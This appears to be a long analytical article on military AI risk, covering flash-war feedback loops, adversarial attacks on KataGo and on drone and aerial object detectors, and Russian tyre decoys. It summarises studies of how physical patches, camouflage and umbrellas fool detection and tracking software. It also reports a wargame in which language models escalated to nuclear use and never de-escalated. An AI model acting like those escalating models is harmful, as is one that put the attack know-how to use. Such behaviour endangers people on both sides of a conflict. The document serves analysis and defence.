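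### From flash crash to "flash war"

By analogy, analysts use the term "flash war" for a conflict that starts or spreads through the reactions of opposing software before people can step in. Part of the comparison holds up well. The fund's program did what its users had set it to do, but it failed because trading volume usually indicates plenty of buyers and that afternoon did not. A count of enemy drones can mislead in the same way if the enemy's drones are there only in response to one's own.

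The crash ended when the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for everyone at the same moment, which it could do because the E-Mini traded on a single electronic platform. Opposing armies share no platform through which anyone could stop both sides at once. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't switch off a country's weapons.

Each country can pause only its own systems. In the stock market, separate pauses by many firms took away buyers when they were most needed. A pause by one country would at least break the loop over the strait, because the other side's software would have no new drones to respond to. But if the attack were real, the country would have stopped defending itself just as the attack began.

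No one can cancel a missile strike after it has happened. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2018) points out that people can generally recover from cascading failures in finance and communications, but may not be able to when the failing software selects targets or fires at incoming aircraft.

In other ways, war is more forgiving than trading because it imposes physical limits. A trader can sell the same contract thousands of times, but a launcher runs out of missiles and a drone takes time to fly anywhere. These limits slow a loop and eventually stop it, though perhaps only after a great deal of damage.

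### Are interactions the greatest risk?

Eckersley's white paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was aimed mainly at the defence community. He warned that enemies could fool or hack machine-learning systems, and that programs which learn by trial and error behave unpredictably in conditions they were not trained for. But he considered the "greatest risk" to be interactions between deployed systems, especially those of opposing nations. He expected these interactions to be extremely complex, impossible to model and liable to fail catastrophically, so countries could start or escalate a war by accident.

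Eckersley's evidence is mostly civilian. Besides the 2010 crash, he cites a graduate student's program that temporarily disabled a large part of the early Internet, and malicious software that in 2016 used hijacked cameras and home routers to interrupt services such as PayPal. These cases show that connected systems can fail in ways their builders did not intend, but they are little evidence of how often armed forces would let such a failure continue. He also notes that weapons with limited automatic responses have existed for decades. He gives no example of one starting a war, though most were built to shoot down missiles and aircraft, not to react to another country's automatic responses.

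Anyone who knows both multipliers can model the loop over the strait with simple arithmetic, so "impossible to model" is also an overstatement. Secrecy prevents the calculation, at least when the rules are simple. This makes Eckersley's main proposal, that rival armed forces study feedback loops together and agree on limits, more promising than his diagnosis suggests. The two countries in the example could agree, without exchanging any code, that neither will send more drones than the other already has there. That would keep the product of their multipliers at or below one.

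But neither country could easily check what number the other had put in its software, and each would gain from cheating if it expected a fight. Eckersley argues that cooperation is in everyone's long-term interest but concedes that distrust is a serious obstacle. He recommends keeping machine learning out of target selection, fire control and most command work until such agreements exist. He also advises against basing decisions largely on an algorithm's recommendation, which would rule out much of what Maven now does.

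### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

In the strait, neither country was trying to exploit the other's rule. Experiments with the board game Go show what can happen when an opponent does try, and researchers can play thousands of games and count the wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program searches through possible continuations before it plays. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

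The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could show a copy of KataGo any position and record its output, but they did not use its internal numbers. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary practised, first against early, weak versions of it and then against stronger ones. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

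So they trained another adversary against the repaired program, with about 14% of KataGo's training budget. It found a different weakness, leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games against it with 4,096 steps of search. For most of each lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture.

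Both adversaries played Go badly and lost to human amateurs, yet they could beat KataGo, which could beat professionals. No single ranking by strength would have predicted all three results. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and in those games it had rarely, if ever, had to defend a ring of stones against this kind of attack. Average skill depends on the positions that usually come up, but an opponent can choose unusual ones.

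In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. By May 2023, the adversary won fewer than one game in 50 against the newest version, even when that version used very little search. The researchers then increased the adversary's training by about half, and it began winning again with a slightly different form of the trick.

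| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Hardened, after the adversary's extra training | 4,096 | 400 | 47% |
| Hardened, after the adversary's extra training | 100,000 | 40 | 17.5% |

More search helped, but at ten million steps KataGo needs over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The 72% is also rough, because with only 50 games the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Hardening was more useful than the headline result suggests. It halved the adversary's win rate at 4,096 steps and increased the computing power needed for each win, and Wang and colleagues think attacks might become impractical with much more hardening.

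An army would have fewer advantages than these researchers did, because it seldom has a copy of the enemy's software to practise on and can't fight the same battle a thousand times. When the adversary played two other strong programs without practising on them, it won only 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against the other. Secrecy thus protected the programs fairly well from an automated attack, but hardly at all from a person who understood the weakness. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous head start. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

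### When a fault looks like an attack

If an enemy can deliberately make software fail, governments have to consider whether an enemy caused each failure. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by its European arm for the British Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI affect strategic stability. A companion study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force.

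The project's summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, sets out findings from five scenarios. The first finding is that even a perceived weakness in Britain's systems would make British defence less credible to enemies and allies, because a weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy expects it to work. Britain could not easily answer such doubts by publishing its test results, since these would also help an attacker. RAND also found that attacks on AI may favour the side on the offensive. In a crisis, that would give each side a reason to strike before the other disabled its systems.

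Escalation and trust depend largely on attribution, which means working out who, if anyone, caused a failure. RAND warns that attacks and ordinary malfunctions can be mistaken for each other. Which is more likely depends heavily on the political mood. As a rough example, suppose a surveillance system breaks down by itself on one day in 100, and an attack on it always succeeds. In peacetime, officers might put the chance of an attack on a given day at one in 1,000. If the system failed, there would then be about a 9% chance that an enemy was responsible. In a crisis, with the chance of an attack at one in 20, that figure would rise to 84%.

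If the system is more brittle and breaks down one day in ten, the crisis figure drops to about 34%. Officers would be slower to blame the enemy for an accident, but an enemy could more easily pass off a real attack as a breakdown.

RAND also identifies two problems that make attribution and escalation harder to manage. Non-state groups can increasingly obtain the means to attack AI, so an attack has more possible suspects. Some communications networks also serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack aimed at conventional forces could accidentally disrupt nuclear ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* adds that a force that poisons an opponent's data only to fool a targeting system might cause wider harm or escalation. American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI system misled their analysts, even without any known data poisoning.

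RAND recommends fallback systems, reviews after serious incidents, and channels for rivals to talk before they respond. These are sensible precautions, but scenarios can only show how a crisis might develop, not how likely it is.

### What have wargames found?

In 2026, researchers at King's College London had three language models play out nuclear crises against one another. The best-known result appears in the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. The 95% is the share of games with "nuclear signalling", though the article's first line presents it as the share with nuclear strikes. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games and GPT-5.2 in 79%, and GPT-5.2 went on to all-out nuclear war in 14%. None of the three models ever chose to accommodate the other side, surrender or de-escalate.

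The effect of deadlines is more relevant to fast-moving weapons. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply, often to the highest levels, when the researchers set an explicit deadline. This fits the concern of SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, that military AI could leave less time for decisions and so raise the risk of miscalculation, even if it isn't connected to nuclear weapons.

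Still, the models were playing national leaders in a simulated crisis, not controlling drones or launchers that react to one another within seconds. Their choices in a game with no real casualties also may not match what they would recommend in a real crisis. The study is stronger evidence against asking a chatbot for strategic advice than it is evidence that a flash war could happen.

People gave more cautious answers in a Washington workshop exercise for the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. Given a scenario of a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region, participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to strikes. They rejected using a nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse against the drones as politically unacceptable. The report concludes that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties drive escalation,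 whether or not a weapon uses AI, but notes that speed and opaque software leave more room for error. The two exercises used different scenarios, so they don't prove that people are more cautious than language models. The experts also had time to talk, which they would not have in a flash war.

### Can slow people stop fast software?

On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off in response to a false warning of a missile attack. Someone had mistakenly transmitted a recorded exercise beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Commanders recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit had raised its alert status.

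The best argument against the flash-war scenario is that commands pass through several people, any of whom can ask for confirmation, refuse or take too long. Governments also have reasons not to start a war, and no algorithm for counting drones takes those reasons into account. In the strait, six minutes would be enough to find the error before A's first drones arrived. But if each step took ten seconds, as it might with jamming or cyberattacks, six minutes would allow 36 steps.

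Human slowness helps only if the software has to wait for a person. A hesitant officer delays the next shot when a Patriot is in semi-automatic mode, but gives the system more time to do damage when it is in automatic mode.

The person also needs information that does not come from the same chain of AI systems. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. If the label marking the strike as fictional is lost along the way, an officer who stops to compare the three documents will find that they agree, even though no strike took place.

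## How can an enemy make a sensor's software see the wrong thing?

An enemy on the ground, like the program that beat KataGo, can't reach the software it is attacking, but it can change what a drone's camera records. Smoke or a net hides a vehicle from both people and software. An adversarial input can make the software miss a vehicle that a person can plainly see.

### How small changes add up

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and returns a score. Suppose a positive score means "tank" and a negative score means "no tank". Images that score zero form the boundary between the two answers. An attacker tries to move an image across this boundary by changing it as little as possible.

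The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each brightness x by a fixed weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A picture of 100 × 100 pixels gives 10,000 inputs, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose the weights, ignoring their signs, average 0.01. An attacker who knows them can brighten every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darken every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score, and together they raise it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. An image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5, so the answer changes from "no tank" to "tank", though few people would notice a 1% change in brightness.

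Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. If all the weights are the same size, noise typically moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. With a million pixels, the attacker's advantage over noise would be a factor of 1,000. A classifier can therefore pass every test with grainy images and still fail when an attacker changes the pixels by no more than the grain does.

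Someone on the ground can't adjust every pixel in a drone's camera by 1%, but they can change a few pixels a lot. A patch that covers 200 of the 10,000 pixels and changes each by 0.5 shifts the score by 200 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 again.

### Does this explain deep networks?

Modern detectors use nonlinear networks, but Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued in 2014 that such networks are close enough to linear for the same sum to apply. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, count that paper among the foundations of the field. Many networks consist of simple units whose output is linear over wide ranges of input. For a small enough change to an image, the whole network therefore behaves like a linear classifier whose weights depend on that image. An attacker who has the network can calculate those weights,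 use them to change the image slightly, and repeat.

This explains how tiny changes can add up, but a shift of 1 matters only if ordinary scores are small. If a real tank changed every pixel by 0.5 in the direction of its weight, it would raise the score by 50, and the attacker's 1 would make little difference. The trained weights must therefore match real tanks only loosely, and the linear argument doesn't explain why training would produce such weights.

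In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that small changes to an image can fool a network because images contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice. To test this, they altered images slightly so that a network misclassified them, relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on the result. The new labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary images with correct labels, so it must have learned from faint patterns that do help predict the correct label. A network that identifies tanks by the sand they stand on in every training image has a cruder form of the same problem.

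Other researchers emphasise the shortage of data. Training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so little determines where the boundary between categories runs through the rest. KataGo's weakness fits this account well, since the ring of stones hardly ever appeared in its training.

The three explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly right. None of them predicts how well a particular pattern will work against a particular detector, so researchers have to measure it.

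### Hiding, inventing and relabelling

An attacker can hide a real object by pushing the detector's confidence in it below the reporting threshold, which causes a false negative. An attacker can also raise the confidence for a patch of empty ground until the detector reports an object there. Or the attacker can leave a correct bounding box in place and change its label, so that the detector reports a truck as a bus.

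Lowering a detector's confidence in one label may not be enough to hide a target. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VFACamou*, a study of clothing meant to hide people from drones, that the detector may still draw an accurate box around the person. They count an attack as successful if the detector reports nothing confidently near the person or labels the person as something else. A human operator might treat those outcomes differently, since a box marked "dog" in the middle of a trench could attract attention that a stretch of trench with no box probably wouldn't.

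Nearly all the experiments on aerial images test whether objects can be hidden from a detector, so they are poor evidence of how easily an enemy could make one report a bus as a tank, which is the error more likely to get civilians killed.

### Attacking a model you don't have

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can calculate its local weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's inner workings. An attacker without a copy of the target model can compute a pattern against another model and hope it also works on the target, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is possible because models trained on similar images tend to learn similar features.

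Clothing patterns designed to hide people from detectors vary widely in how well they work. Yan and colleagues computed one pattern against a detector called Faster R-CNN. In digital tests, it hid people from that detector 93% of the time and from seven others between 40% and 96% of the time. A second pattern, computed against YOLOv8, hid people from the seven detectors other than YOLOv8 between 14% and 79% of the time.

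In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage for a whole car. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. In simulation, the camouflage cut the average precision of YOLOv3, the detector they used to compute it, from 0.53 to 0.02. It also worked well against several other conventional detectors. It was much less effective against two larger models, lowering DINO's score from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67.

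A pattern tailored very precisely to one model may work less well on other models than a cruder pattern would. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) computed two kinds of pattern to fool software that tracks a person from a drone. The kind that worked better on the models used to compute it was about a third as effective as the other kind on different models.

### Why is it harder outside a computer?

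In a digital test, the researcher edits the image's pixels to put the pattern exactly where it should go. A real pattern has to be printed and placed on a surface that may be curved or dirty, and the drone's camera then captures it in different light and from different angles and distances.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied decals for vehicle roofs and built some of these limits into the design. They printed and scanned a colour chart to find which colours their printer could produce, and they kept each decal small enough for a flat roof panel. Distance was a severe limit. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across. The design had 256 elements across the same width, so the camera averaged about seven of them into each pixel and lost the fine detail.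 A longer lens would restore some of that detail, so the number of pixels on the target matters more than altitude itself.

Restricting the decal's design to the printer's colours made it more effective against three of the six standard models that label every pixel of an image, and less effective against some others. Shrestha and colleagues could not explain why.

To make a pattern work in real conditions, designers usually optimise it over many views at once instead of for a single photograph. They simulate thousands of combinations of angle, distance and light, and look for the pattern that gives the object the lowest average detector score across them. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. When Yan and colleagues left out the variation in scale, their attack's success rate against the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 93% to 59%.

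But a pattern designed to work on every vehicle and from every view is less effective than one fitted to a single image. Shrestha and colleagues tested both kinds on 24 simulated images, using a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. When they fitted a separate patch to each image, without printing limits, every attack succeeded, and the model missed 47% of the vehicle pixels that the patches didn't cover. A single patch for all vehicles and views succeeded on 58% of the images and made the model miss only 6.5% of the uncovered pixels. With printing limits, those figures fell to 42% and 3%, so the decal hid little more than the part of the roof underneath it, as any opaque cover would.

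A camouflage pattern that works well on average can still fail in some conditions. Lou and colleagues' program therefore searches for the angles and lighting where the pattern works worst and improves it there.

### Patches seen from the air

Researchers showed in the 2010s that adversarial images could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, and that a single printed patch could dominate a classifier's answer whatever else was in the picture. In 2020, Richard den Hollander and colleagues presented patches meant to hide objects on the ground from an aerial detector, and found that they worked less well from further away. In 2022, Andrew Du and colleagues put printed patches on and around real cars and reported that the attack also worked in the physical world. A team led by Hartnett tested printed patches against overhead detectors the same year and concluded that the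 attack was much harder than in earlier settings, and that the threat might be lower than previous work implied.

Woo and Lee's 2026 paper compares how adversarial patches perform in simulation and outdoors. They designed the patches to fool a version of the YOLOv3 detector retrained on overhead pictures of cars. One was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof, and another was a set of long strips on the ground around the car. In simulation, the strips cut the detector's score for the car by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof patch.

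Outdoors, the roof patch instead worked better than the strips. From about 40 metres up, beside a street, the patch cut the score by 66% to 80%, compared with 25% to 57% for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on an exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disrupt them, while a roof patch moves with the car. From a drone at 60 metres over a car park, the roof patch cut the score by 25% to 79%.

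These outdoor measurements may come from Du and colleagues' 2022 study, which the caption of the results table cites. They cover three cars in more than 7,000 video frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A car whose score starts well above the threshold may also stay above it, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a missed car.

Simulating rain, fog and snow during the design helped by one measure but not by another, though Woo and Lee conclude that it did not help. The roof patch designed with simulated weather cut the detector's score by 54%, compared with 73% for the patch designed without it. However, it reduced average precision slightly more, to 4.1% instead of 6.0%. An enemy who wants to hide a car presumably cares more about average precision, because it reflects whether the detector finds the car.

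### How much does the pattern itself do?

Covering a car's roof with even a random patch makes the car harder to recognise. In Woo and Lee's simulation, average precision was 56% for uncovered cars, 20% with a random patch on the roof and 6% with the computed one. The random patch alone accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost, so reporting only the fall from 56% to 6% would overstate the effect of the computed pattern.

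Shrestha and colleagues subtract the effect of an ordinary decal of the same size throughout. Against one detector, their computed decal succeeded in 5.3% of cases and the ordinary one in 4.9%. None of the four detectors they tried lost more than 2.6 percentage points to the computed pattern itself. Models that label every pixel were more vulnerable, and one lost almost 60 points.

Even against a vulnerable model, an attack's success depended on the camera's angle and distance. In simulations against one of these models, the success rate was 29% when the camera looked almost straight down and zero when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical. In views from nearly overhead, the success rate fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

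Shrestha and colleagues tested the attack physically by sticking printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographing them from distances matching the simulated altitudes. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs with and without the decal. Their simulation had predicted a success rate of about 12% in such views. If that were the true rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time, so the test can't rule it out. By their calculation, the test shows only that the rate is probably below 13.3%. That limit is too low, because the photographs came from just seven camera positions. If those count as only seven independent attempts, the limit rises to about 35%.

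The one success came from a photograph taken closer than the simulated range. This is consistent with the finding that these decals work best from nearby, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often they work.

### From a simulated car to a toy one

Lou and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of methods. They tested six kinds of whole-car camouflage, including their own, in a driving simulator and on a 1:24 model car. Both tests used the YOLOv3 detector, and a lower average precision means the camouflage worked better.

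| Camouflage | Simulated car | Toy car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DTA (2022) | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GCAC (2025) | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| GRAC (2025) | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| RAUCA-E2E (2025) | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| R-PGA (2026) | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The columns start from different levels because the simulated pictures, which included fog and darkness, were harder for the detector even without camouflage. Relative to those starting levels, R-PGA cut the detector's score by 96% in simulation and 69% on the toy, while DTA cut it by 63% in simulation and 9% on the toy.

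Simulation was also a poor guide to which camouflage would work best. ACTIVE was the weakest of the six on the simulated car but the second best on the toy, while GRAC went from second best to second worst. Light explains part of the difference, since GRAC did much worse in dim light than in normal light. An army that relied on simulation alone might choose the wrong camouflage or prepare for the wrong threats.

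The toy test is an easy version of the problem. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-sized car, and the toy had no mud on it. Lou and colleagues also tested their competitors' methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Camouflage for soldiers

Early adversarial patterns looked like garish static, which would give a soldier away to human observers. Researchers now try to design patterns that deceive both people and machines. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research organisation Fraunhofer presented at a military communications conference, starts from a fixed set of camouflage colours and changes only the shapes of the coloured areas. The result resembles the angular "splinter" camouflage that some armies have worn.

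In tests on computer-generated people, a modern detector had an average precision of 0.59 to 0.70 against ordinary patterns in these colours and 0.26 to 0.29 against the computed patterns. The computed patterns also worked, to varying degrees, against several other versions of the same family of detectors. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers kept the shapes but used a different set of colours, and the patterns tolerated only limited changes to even a single colour. Sun-faded dye or rain-soaked cloth might therefore spoil the pattern. The researchers left physical tests for later work.

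Yan and colleagues printed a pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and used a drone to film a person wearing them outdoors. They concluded that the clothes remained effective as the pose, angle and distance changed. The test had only one wearer, and its success rate counts every frame in which a detector missed that person, including frames in which it would have missed someone in ordinary clothes. They also designed the pattern for a camera 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so it may work less well against a drone directly overhead.

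### The umbrella that pulled drones closer

In a study that appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Xie and colleagues used a patterned umbrella to make drones come too close to the person they were following, rather than lose track of that person.

Many drones that follow a person estimate distance from the size of the tracking box. An object's apparent height in a simple camera is

p = f × s / d

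where f depends on the lens, s is the object's real height and d its distance. If the box gets smaller, the drone takes this to mean that the person is walking away, and flies forward until the box returns to its original size. Suppose a drone is following someone from 12 metres, and the pattern makes the tracker shrink its box to a third of the person's height. The drone will then keep approaching until it is 4 metres away, where that small part of the umbrella looks as tall as the whole person did at 12.

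Xie and colleagues first tested this on a drone they had built, with tracking software they knew in full. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, stopping when the box was back to its original size. They used seven starting distances from 6 to 12 metres and counted how often the drone ended up within 9 metres (the range of a net gun), within 6 metres (the range of a known attack that projects light into a drone's cameras) or within half a metre, where it would crash. The rates for 9 and 6 metres were close to 100%, but some runs had started inside those ranges, so the crash results are more informative. Two patterns that kept shrinking the box as the drone approached brought the drone within half a metre every time, while the other four never did.

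They then flew three commercial drones whose software they did not know, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started at 12 metres. It came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 normally follow from about 2 metres. The Neo crashed in six of its ten flights and the HoverAir in eight. With so few flights, the true crash rate for the HoverAir could be from about 44% to 97%.

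Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these drones. It showed a shape that resembled a standing human, and it was not one of the patterns that had done best in the white-box tests. It is unclear whether the drones needed a computed pattern or just locked on to a small picture of a person. In digital tests against the tracker this pattern was made for, a plain photograph of the target on the umbrella did slightly better than the pattern (46% against 42%). But a photograph did badly when the person and place were unfamiliar, and Xie and colleagues report no flights with one against the commercial drones.

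The deception itself seems genuine. Some colourful umbrellas failed, so holding one up is not enough, and a recording of the DJI controller's screen shows the tracking box shrinking on to a small part of the pattern.

Being drawn within reach of a net gun is a serious failure for a surveillance drone, since whoever catches it can also study its software. The same trick would do little against a drone meant to crash into its target, because that drone closes the distance anyway. A misplaced box might still spoil its aim, though.

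### Infrared and radar

A thermal camera records heat, so ink that changes only a vehicle's colour may not affect the image. An attacker has to control how warm different parts of the surface appear. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who made clothing with aerogel, a very light insulating material. To a thermal camera, the clothing's warm and cool areas looked rather like a QR code, and the pattern fooled detectors even while the wearers moved. A vehicle presents further difficulties because its engine heats up and the sun warms one side more than the other.

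Radar is harder to deceive in this way, at least without transmitting a signal. A radar image shows how strongly each part of an object reflects radio waves, so an attacker would have to add reflectors or absorbing material in the right places. The reflection from a vehicle can change sharply when the radar moves by a few degrees, which makes it harder to find an arrangement that works from many angles. Much of the published work on fooling radar classifiers instead alters stored radar images, which an enemy in the field can't do. This work shows that the classifiers have weaknesses, but not that an enemy could exploit them by adding material to a vehicle.

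### Would it work on a military model?

The camera experiments all used civilian software. Most of the detectors were trained on public photographs in which people and cars are common and armoured vehicles are rare. The drones that crashed were consumer products, and Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy one and reverse-engineer it. An enemy can't buy a military drone but may recover one that has crashed, and would then be much closer to a white-box attack.

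Without a captured copy, the enemy would have to rely on transfer. In these studies, transfer ranged from almost complete to almost none, and even the highest rates were between models trained to find the same kinds of object, often on the same pictures. A military model trained on drone video of tanks might have learned quite different patterns from those in public models, or many of the same ones if its developers started from a public model, as developers often do. Nobody seems to have published a test that would show which is true.

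## Which of these deceptions work in war?

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND (2022) found that attacks designed to hide objects threaten the US Department of Defense less than academic work implies. Many require knowledge an enemy is unlikely to have, or changes it can't make in the field, and older tricks are often cheaper and more effective.

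### The RAND study

Zhang and colleagues imagined American forces searching for one valuable enemy object with cameras, radio interception and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes collected along the sensor's flight path. Software searches the data, and people check only what it reports. The enemy can paint or cover things and alter its own radio signals, but can't change images inside American computers. An enemy with that kind of access could do more harm in other ways. The study covers only hiding, not decoys.

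For the camera test, the team attached printed patches to a Jeep and drove it around a desert property while a drone filmed from as high as 400 feet. The team had full copies of the three detectors it was attacking, which is the best case for an attacker. When the patches were added to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. In the real footage, the patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Even at that height, in the examples the team published, the software found the Jeep but reported it as two objects. The team estimated that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field.

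The team also simulated the use of corner reflectors against radar. These are cheap metal shapes that return a very bright echo. Putting one on each vehicle cut a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, while scattering them at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its average precision back to 56%.

The best evidence that simpler tricks can work better than computed attacks comes from audio. The accuracy of a program that identified Mandarin speakers fell from 82% to 70% under a computed attack, to 56% with added static, and to 32% with a slightly reduced sampling rate. The comparison is a little unfair, because the computed attack was designed to fool transcription software, not software that identifies speakers.

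In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre recounts a test in which US Marines fooled a robot's detector. Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training the detector on Marines walking about. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. This is an anecdote about a briefly trained prototype, but the Marines needed no computer or copy of the model, only a guess that its training had not included behaviour such as somersaulting.

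### Which of its premises still hold?

The team's own results weaken the claim that an attacker needs a lot of knowledge. In a separate test, they cut an image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when they had full knowledge of the model, and to 18% when they had neither its design nor its training data. The pictures were tiny and the attacker could alter every pixel, so these figures don't carry over to a battlefield. But they suggest that secrecy protects a model only slightly, and that an enemy's main difficulty is getting a pattern in front of the camera that is large enough for the camera to resolve.

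Zhang and colleagues also calculated that a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would still fail once every 3.3 seconds on average (at 30 frames a second), often enough for software to track a vehicle. They acknowledge assuming that errors in different frames are unrelated, which is unlikely for neighbouring frames. In ten minutes of video the patch would fail in 180 frames, but these could all fall within the same six seconds, as the vehicle turned a corner. The software would then lose the vehicle for the rest of the time.

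RAND's assumption about distance is the most outdated. Its example was an aircraft watching from 25,000 feet, whereas much of the recognition in Ukraine is now done on cheap drones that fly right up to their targets. Such a drone's camera will eventually resolve any pattern, but it may resolve a small patch too late for the patch to work, since a drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 30 metres in about a second. Large stripes across a whole truck are visible from much further away. The 30-metre limit also isn't universal. In other outdoor tests, printed roof patches lowered a detector's score at a distance of 60 metres, and Du (2022) called the threat to software for satellite images "palpable" in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*.

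RAND found no practical method for adversarial attacks on radar in 2022, but researchers have since been working on some. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include US Army scientists, proposed placing extra reflecting objects around a target. *SAAIPAA* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) looked for physical attacks that work from different viewing angles. Neither paper is evidence that anyone has tried these attacks in a war.

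The claim that there are simpler tricks than computed patterns has held up best. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) still warns that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, and adds that breaking into the computers is often more practical for an attacker who can reach them. None of the tricks that Russia and Ukraine are publicly known to have used against recognition software seems to have needed a computed pattern.

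### Tyres and painted outlines

On 28 August 2023, a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. By October 2024, Russia was doing the same at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, with up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024).

Outsiders disagreed about the purpose of the tyres. Some thought they were physical protection, and a NATO official told CNN that they were probably meant to defend against drones, according to Aussiedlerbote's *The enigma surrounding the Russian plane with tire coverings*. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that they broke up the aircraft's heat pattern. Some cruise missiles compare their infrared camera's image with a stored picture, and Ukraine had recently adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to attack targets on land.

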